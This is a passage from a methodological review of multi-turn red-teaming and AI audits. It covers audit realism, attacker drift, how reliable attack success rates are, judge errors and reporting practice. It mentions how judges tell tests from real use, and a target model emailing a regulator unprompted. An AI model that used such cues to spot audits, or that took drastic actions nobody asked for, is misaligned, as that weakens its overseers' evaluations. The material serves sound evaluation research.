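A chatbot audit may involve no code or tools, so the natural next step is to make the user's messages more realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to do this. The researchers gave the auditor access to a model that was trained on many real users' messages and could write new ones on request. The auditor described a message, received several versions and sent one to the target.

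This approach was tested in 50 audits for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When the judge saw only the first message of each conversation, the win rate rose from 23% to 47%, close to the level at which the judge could no longer tell the difference. When the judge saw the whole conversation, the win rate did not improve.

The judge's written reasoning helps explain why. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour as a sign of a test in 7% of cases, down from 21%, but it continued to cite the harmful subject matter and the shape of the conversation. In one case, it wrote that real people in a mental health crisis "rarely follow such a neat narrative arc". When the judge mistook a real conversation for a test, it often cited the harmful subject but rarely the neat arc. The arc is therefore the more useful clue, and the auditor could address it.

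Some remedies for drift could make audits less realistic by producing a neat arc, in which the attacker never gets distracted and each message builds on the last. Owiredu-Ashley's instruction never to acknowledge the target's tone could do this, because real users do thank chatbots and comment on their answers. The simulated patients' 20-turn plans also build in a steady escalation. No study has yet measured how either technique affects the realism win rate, so a tester who uses one to keep an attacker on-task should measure that effect.

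### When realism pulls the auditor off its task

The opposite problem is better documented. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that improving realism can cause the auditor to stray from its assignment. Their method, critique refinement, works on each auditor message before the target sees it:

1. The auditor writes four possible messages.
2. A copy of the target model criticises each one and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
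3. The auditor rewrites the message, and a copy of the target model picks the more realistic of the two versions. Steps 2 and 3 happen twice for each message.
4. The four resulting messages compete in pairs, with a copy of the target model as referee, and the winner goes to the target.

The researchers used 149 of Petri's scenarios with a limit of 30 turns. They prevented the auditor from returning to earlier points, so each audit was a single conversation.

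| Target | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

They also had two judge models rate how well each audit kept to its intended purpose, which they call seed adherence. The judges gave a score x from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescaled it:

adherence = (x − 1) / 9

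In audits of GPT-5.5, adherence fell from 0.88 to 0.73, or from about 8.9 to 7.6 on the original scale. It fell modestly for the other three targets. This is one of the few published measurements of whether an auditor stays on its task. However, the judges scored each audit as a whole, so the scores don't show at which turn the auditor strayed, and the researchers didn't check them against human ratings.

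More rounds of rewriting steadily lowered adherence while making audits more realistic. Choosing among more first drafts barely changed realism. Ahlqvist and colleagues then replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. Adherence recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the criticism, although this test was small (n = 10). GPT-5.5's criticism took the purpose of the test into account about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also refused more often to comment on high-stakes messages, which left them closer to the auditor's original intention.

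Here the pressure to drift came from a critic outside the conversation. After each turn, the auditor's history contained only the winning message, not the drafts and criticism behind it. If that message had been softened, the auditor would have had a slightly milder conversation to build on. This resembles the theory that small biases build up, except that in the theory the biases come from the two speakers.

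The win rate also rose in scenarios where adherence stayed within half a point of its original level on the ten-point scale, so wandering off the subject doesn't account for all of the added realism. An audit can become more realistic while keeping its purpose, but the researchers found no version of the method that avoided some loss of adherence altogether.

The more realistic audits also changed the targets' behaviour. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for the two Claude models and Gemini but fell for GPT-5.5. The fall persisted in scenarios where the audit kept to its purpose, so it is not fully explained by GPT-5.5's audits having strayed furthest. The researchers attribute it to the realistic audits lacking certain blunt set-ups. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 had sometimes taken drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found evidence of wrongdoing and could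 not reach anyone responsible. The realistic audits usually provided someone to contact, and GPT-5.5 reported the problem to them instead.

### Spending the same money on more turns

Critique refinement takes a lot of compute, so Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried using a similar amount on longer audits. They raised the limit from 30 turns to 235, let the auditor return to earlier points and try again, and required it to use every turn. They then scored each branch of the conversation separately.

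The most concerning branch of each long audit scored higher than both the ordinary 30-turn audit and the one with critique refinement, so turns after the first few can still be productive. But a typical audit had five to nine branches, depending on the target, and picking the most concerning one inflates the score. Kour and colleagues' comparison of one request with five has the same problem.

The long audits were less realistic. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, even the most realistic branch of each audit had an average win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios. The selected branches had three to five times as many words as ordinary audits, which may have made them easier to recognize as audits.

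These results don't show what would happen in a single conversation of 235 turns, because each return to an earlier point removes any pleasantries or repetition from the target's transcript but not from the auditor's. The auditor could therefore become repetitive even while the target starts afresh.

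## How degenerate conversations change attack success rates

Testers usually measure attack success rates to learn whether one target is safer than another, or whether a new version is safer than the last. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success rates often can't support these comparisons.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates the rate in a wider population of patients. They define that probability with a threat model, which specifies what counts as a failure, what objectives an attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as the number of attempts.

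Comparing two success rates requires conceptual coherence, meaning that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The share of patients alive after two years on a new drug, for example, is not worth comparing with the share alive after three years on the old one. The comparison also requires measurement validity, meaning that each rate measures its own probability accurately. A rate has low validity if the judge makes mistakes or if the supposedly harmful requests are harmless. One published set of harmful requests includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

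When the attacker drifts off its goal, the test estimates something different. Suppose the threat model is a user who spends 30 turns pressing a cooking assistant to name a brand of frying pan. If the attacker starts discussing rye bread after turn 7, the test measures how often the assistant fails before this attacker gives up. That may still be worth knowing, but it isn't the probability that the assistant fails within 30 turns of pressure.

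The number of attempts matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 attempts at each request, of which only the most promising had to work, while the other was scored on a single reply. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds is

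1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this comes to 98%. The researchers also sent each plain request to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with no attack method, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published methods had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

Multi-turn success rates usually count a whole conversation as a success if even one reply in 30 is bad. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts measures that require an attack to work at least once with those that require it to work every time. An attack that works half the time succeeds at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, but succeeds in all five only 3% of the time. A tester who runs five conversations per objective could report either figure from the same transcripts.

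Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, found that the ranking of multi-turn attack methods changed substantially when they controlled the number of turns and retries and the choice of judge. But giving every method the same turn limit doesn't guarantee the same number of attacks, because an attacker may stop attacking before it reaches the limit, for example after seven turns.

### How lapses can reverse a ranking

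A simple model shows how much this could matter. It is an illustration and isn't fitted to any data. Suppose the target fails with probability p on each on-task turn. After each turn, the attacker lapses for good with probability h, and an attacker that has lapsed never succeeds. The probability of getting through one turn with neither a success nor a lapse is

q = (1 − p)(1 − h)

To succeed on turn t, the attacker has to get through t − 1 such turns and then succeed, which has probability pq^(t−1). Adding this up over T turns gives

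ASR = p + pq + pq² + … + pq^(T−1) = p(1 − q^T) / (1 − q)

The table compares a weaker target, which fails on 5% of on-task turns, with a sturdier one, which fails on 4%.

| Target and attacker | 5 turns | 10 turns | 30 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker target, no lapses | 23% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| Weaker target, 1% chance of a lapse per turn | 22% | 39% | 71% | 84% |
| Weaker target, 10% chance of a lapse per turn | 19% | 27% | 34% | 34% |
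| Sturdier target, no lapses | 18% | 34% | 71% | 98% |

Over 30 turns, a persistent attacker succeeds against the weaker target 79% of the time and against the sturdier one 71% of the time, which ranks them correctly. If the attacker has a 10% chance of giving up the attack after each turn, but only against the weaker target, its success rate there falls to 34% and the weaker target looks much safer than the sturdier one. Even a 1% chance lowers the rate to 71%, so the two targets tie.

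Running more conversations would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Longer conversations wouldn't help either, because with these lapses the weaker target's score can't exceed p / (1 − q), or 34.5%. If the success rate stops rising as the turn limit increases, the target could therefore be resisting the attacks, or most of the attackers could have stopped attacking.

The ranking reverses only if the attacker lapses more often against one target than the other. If the chance of a lapse were 10% against both, the scores would be 34% and 29%, which are far too low but in the right order. Unequal lapse rates are plausible. In Ko and Geiping's debates, how far a model moved depended on its partner, and all three attacker refusals that Owiredu-Ashley recorded came in conversations with the same target.

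Nobody has published a measurement of h, and h may not be constant. In Owiredu-Ashley's trial runs, drift began after about turn 15. If every attacker stopped at turn 15, the weaker target would score 54%, still well below the sturdier target's 71%. If attackers sometimes return to their objective, the model overestimates the loss.

### Why thirty looping turns may be worth about two

A target that refused a request at turn 5 will probably refuse the same request at turn 6. The lapse model would still count each turn as a fresh chance of success, because an attacker in a loop is still on-task.

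Statisticians describe this kind of dependence with the autocorrelation ρ, the correlation between each value in a series and the next. If the correlation fades geometrically with distance, n turns carry roughly as much information about an average as

n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent turns. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, uses this expression as the most cautious of several corrections for conversation data. With 30 turns and ρ = 0.9, it gives 1.6. It is an approximation for long series, and the exact figure for 30 turns is about 2.3.

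The number of independent turns matters a lot when a test finds no failure. Thirty independent turns without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above 9.5% per turn, while two would rule out only a rate above 78%.

An autocorrelation of 0.9 is an assumed value for a severe loop. Schessl measured 66 properties of 202 conversations between people and chatbots, and only running totals, which carry earlier turns forward by design, reached that level. Labels for whether a reply was manipulative had a median autocorrelation of 0.35, at which 30 turns give about as much information as 14 independent ones. No such measurements exist for looping red-teaming conversations. A tester can't always calculate autocorrelation from the judge's scores, because it is undefined when the target refuses every time and the scores never vary. Measuring how closely each attacker message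 resembles the earlier ones is more practical.

Whole conversations can also depend on each other, for example when mode collapse has left the attacker with one approach. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends handling such cases with clustered standard errors, which treat related results as a group instead of as separate pieces of evidence. When Schessl reanalysed recorded counselling sessions, using whole recordings as the unit instead of single utterances widened the margins of error by a median factor of 1.7.

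### Failures that real users may never cause

Lapses and loops usually make a target look safer than it is, but a strange conversation can also make it look less safe by causing a failure that no real user would encounter.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail customer-service tasks. Simulated users made the AI agents look worse than they were on difficult tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones, and they exposed different failures than people did. An attacker model is also a simulated user, so similar errors are likely in red teaming, though the study didn't involve attacks.

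Suppose a target trades spiritual verse with an attacker for 20 turns and then breaks one of its rules. This is plausible because Claude Opus 4 entered its "spiritual bliss" state in about 13% of Anthropic's audits. Whether the failure should count as a successful attack depends on the threat model. It is weak evidence of how the target would behave with ordinary customers of a cooking website. But if the threat model includes anyone who can send messages, the failure should count, because a person could send the same messages the attacker did.

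The tester can check how much the strange context matters by sending the attacker's last request in a fresh conversation. If the target refuses it there, the tester should report the original failure separately and describe the context. Such failures are still worth reporting because people also have long and strange conversations with chatbots, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

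### Judges that mistake politeness for success

A judge can be wrong in either direction. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. In their example, two targets both fail half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. One still scores 46% and the other 60%, because the judge flags the second target's replies more readily. Overall accuracy therefore isn't enough to make a comparison fair.

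Degenerate conversations can raise the attack success rate (ASR) with one judge and lower it with another. Some judges count any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so they would count a friendly reply about rye bread as a successful attack. A judge that looks for harmful content would mark the same reply safe.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 14 used refusal phrases to judge success. They also had eight automated judges score the same 1,040 replies, half from each of two models. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was weaker:

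| Who judged the replies | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A single annotator produced the human labels, and the HarmBench gap could be due to chance. OpenAI Moderation's errors are clearer. It flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the annotator didn't count as successes, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

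*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a run in which most of the reported successes were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that simple pattern-matching judges flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless replies. If 5% of attempts really succeed, the share of flagged replies that are genuine is

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 14%

False positives are a bigger problem in long conversations because the judge has more chances to make one. If it wrongly flags 1% of replies at random, 26% of harmless 30-turn conversations will contain at least one flagged reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes false positives building up in a similar way when an attack makes many attempts at the same request. In that study, people checked 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged and found only 1,437 of them, or 22%, harmful. (The paper prints the percentages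 the wrong way round.) Four other judges often did little better than chance on these replies. But the sample contains only replies that the first judge had flagged, so it leaves out the plain refusals that are easy to classify, and it can't be used to estimate how many harmful replies that judge missed.

Results also depend on how much of the conversation the judge reads. In the large public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the judge scored only the agent's final turn. Such a judge would miss an early failure in a long red-teaming conversation. Scoring every reply separately would catch that failure but miss one spread over several turns. For example, the cooking assistant might mention a foundry in Tennessee at turn 4 and say at turn 9 that it was founded in 1896, which together identify a brand that neither reply names.

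A judge can avoid both problems by reading the whole conversation and scoring each reply separately, as one of the judges in *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) did with simulated legal witnesses. It still needs a strict definition of success, because a cooperative reply can move an attack forward without achieving its objective, as *GreyZone* (2026) notes about attacks on AI agents. For the cooking assistant, a reply should count only if it names a brand or gives details that identify one, not if it just discusses what makes a good pan. Reaching the goal also doesn't show that a conversation went properly, since most of the echoing customers in the hotel and car experiments completed their purchases.

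### Success per on-task turn

The simplest correction for lapses is to divide the number of successes by the number of on-task turns. In the lapse model, 100 conversations with the weaker target and a 10% chance of a lapse per turn produce about 34 successes in 683 on-task turns, or 5.0%. The sturdier target, with no lapses, produces 71 in 1,765, or 4.0%, so the correction restores the right ranking.

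Someone has to decide which turns are on-task, and a judge can do a first pass. The judge in *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (2026) scores how far each turn advances the objective and flags conversations that have lost all connection to it. But a low progress score doesn't prove that the attacker has gone off-task, because it may be using several turns to build trust.

The correction can also overshoot when some objectives are harder than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own probability of success, which is more realistic than a single p. Suppose attacks succeed on 15% of on-task turns for half of the objectives and on 1% for the other half. A persistent attacker soon achieves the easy objectives and spends most of its 30 turns on the hard ones, so it averages 3.8% per on-task turn. An attacker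 with a 10% chance of lapsing lapses early on many of the hard objectives and averages 5.5% against the same target. Comparing results separately for each objective removes this error.

The probability can also change during a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested three open models on two harmful objectives. Nearly all first replies were safe, but the share of safe replies fell as low as 15% in longer conversations. In Owiredu-Ashley's experiment, by contrast, the targets settled into refusals. If failures tend to come late, an attacker that lapses early will miss them, and averaging over the early turns will not correct for this.

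### When lapses depend on the target's replies

Survival analysis takes the timing into account. Medical researchers developed it for studies in which some patients leave early. A patient who leaves is "censored", meaning that the patient is counted as under observation only until then.

*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies this to conversations, with the first unsafe reply as the event and conversations that stay safe for ten turns as censored. If dₜ is the number of conversations that fail at turn t and nₜ is the number still under observation, the estimated share that stays safe through turn t is

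S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂) … (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

A tester can also treat each attacker lapse as censoring. In the lapse model, this gives the 79% success rate that a persistent attacker would achieve. If objectives differ in difficulty, the tester can give each one its own baseline risk at every turn, as *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) does for AI agents.

The method works only if lapses are unrelated to how likely the target is to fail. Otherwise the censoring is informative and biases the result. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* gives the example of patients who change hospitals because their treatment isn't working. These patients are more likely than others to stop the treatment, and the researchers lose track of them just before they do.

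In red teaming, a target that is close to giving in might become warm and talkative, which could draw the attacker into small talk. Suppose that in half of the conversations the target is soft, failing on 9% of on-task turns, and the attacker has a 20% chance of lapsing after each turn. In the other half, the target is firm, failing on 1% of turns, and the attacker never lapses. Over 30 turns, the results would be:

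| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Persistent attacker, no lapses | 60% |
| Ordinary ASR | 30% |
| Survival analysis with lapses as censoring | 40% |

Survival analysis recovers only a third of the shortfall in the measured attack success rate, because conversations in which the target refuses firmly make up a growing share of those still under observation. If firm refusals were instead what caused conversations to degenerate, survival analysis would overestimate the success rate.

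Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) had a related difficulty in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, which measured how long nine models kept giving correct answers under pressure. Sudden changes of subject made a wrong answer more likely, but conversations that had drifted further in total were less likely to fail. They suggest that the models adapted. The models most easily thrown off by a change of subject may also have already failed, leaving the more resistant ones.

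Medical researchers sometimes correct for informative censoring by weighting patients. *Informative Censoring*, a paper on COVID-19 deaths, gives an example of 100 hospital patients, 80 of whom go home. Each of the remaining 20 counts five times, so together they represent all 100. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* describes a more detailed version, which recalculates each patient's weight at every visit from what the researchers know so far.

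A tester could likewise estimate, from the transcript so far, the chance that an attacker would still be on-task, and weight each on-task conversation by the inverse of that chance. In the example with soft and firm targets, a conversation with a soft target whose attacker is still on-task would count 1.25 times at turn 2 but about 650 times at turn 30. One such conversation could decide the result at turn 30, and most runs wouldn't contain any. The weights also depend on the tester recognising which conversations are prone to lapses. Preventing lapses is therefore much better than trying to correct for them afterwards.

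### Restarts, control conversations and human readers

A tester can limit the effect of lapses by starting fresh conversations. With the weaker target and a 10% chance of a lapse per turn, a single 30-turn conversation succeeds 34% of the time. Splitting the same 30 turns into three conversations of ten raises the chance of at least one success to 62%, and six conversations of five raise it to 71%.

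Replacing one long conversation with three short ones changes the threat model. The short conversations represent a user who gives up and comes back twice, and they can't reveal a failure that takes 20 turns to develop. Counting the attack as successful if any of the three works also raises the success rate, because the attacker gets three attempts. A tester should also report the success rate of a single short conversation, and run some long ones in which a person checks that the attacker is still on task.

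Control conversations help identify what causes flagged replies. If a harmless simulated user talks to the target for 30 turns and the judge flags 20% of those conversations, an attack success rate of 34% is much less alarming. But this control doesn't catch every judge error. For example, OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, and a harmless user would seldom prompt such refusals.

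Letting two copies of the attacker talk to each other beforehand can show which habits to look for, but someone still has to read the transcripts of the real attacks.

Human readers should check every flagged success and a random sample of the unflagged conversations. If they read 60 unflagged conversations and find no successful attacks, they can be 95% confident that the judge missed successes in no more than about 5% of all the unflagged conversations. They can also mark which turns are on-task and which only repeat earlier ones. Their judgements have limits too. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may not be able to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false.

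### What to report about a run

Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they count as harmful and give the judge's prompt, version and cutoff score. Chouldechova and colleagues add that researchers should report the judge's accuracy separately for each target. Owiredu-Ashley recommends publishing the scores turn by turn and recording the attacker's failures. *ACEA* (2026), a system for testing attackers against defenders, counts an attack as a success only if it meets an objective declared in advance, and lists other disclosures separately. If the tester has specified what evidence would prove a success, ACEA saves the matching text so that others can check the verdict.

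*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the standard margin-of-error formula for runs with fewer than a few hundred data points, which includes many red-teaming runs. Most margins of error also ignore mistakes by the judge. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) found that the accuracy of four automated judges on one type of attack ranged from 64% to 89%, and it reported a separate interval for judge error with each success rate.

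For the cooking assistant, a report might contain the following entries, with invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A customer who presses for a brand of cookware for up to 30 turns |
| Models | Name, version and settings of the attacker, target and judge |
| Instructions | The attacker's full objective, repeated every five turns |
| Stopping rule | First brand name or turn 30, with no restarts |
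| Successes | 68 of 200 conversations (34%, with a 95% interval of 28% to 41%) |
| Other endings | Attacker lapsed in 130 and was still on-task at turn 30 in 2 |
| On-task turns | 1,367, with a success on 5.0% of them |
| Repetition | 22% of on-task turns nearly repeated an earlier request |
| Judge | Read the whole conversation and scored every reply |
| Human check | Confirmed 64 of the 68 successes and found one missed failure in 60 other conversations |
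| Control | Judge flagged 3 of 100 conversations with a harmless user |

The attacker lapsed in 130 of the 200 conversations, so a more persistent attacker would probably have succeeded more often. The tester can publish all of this without revealing the wording of any attack.
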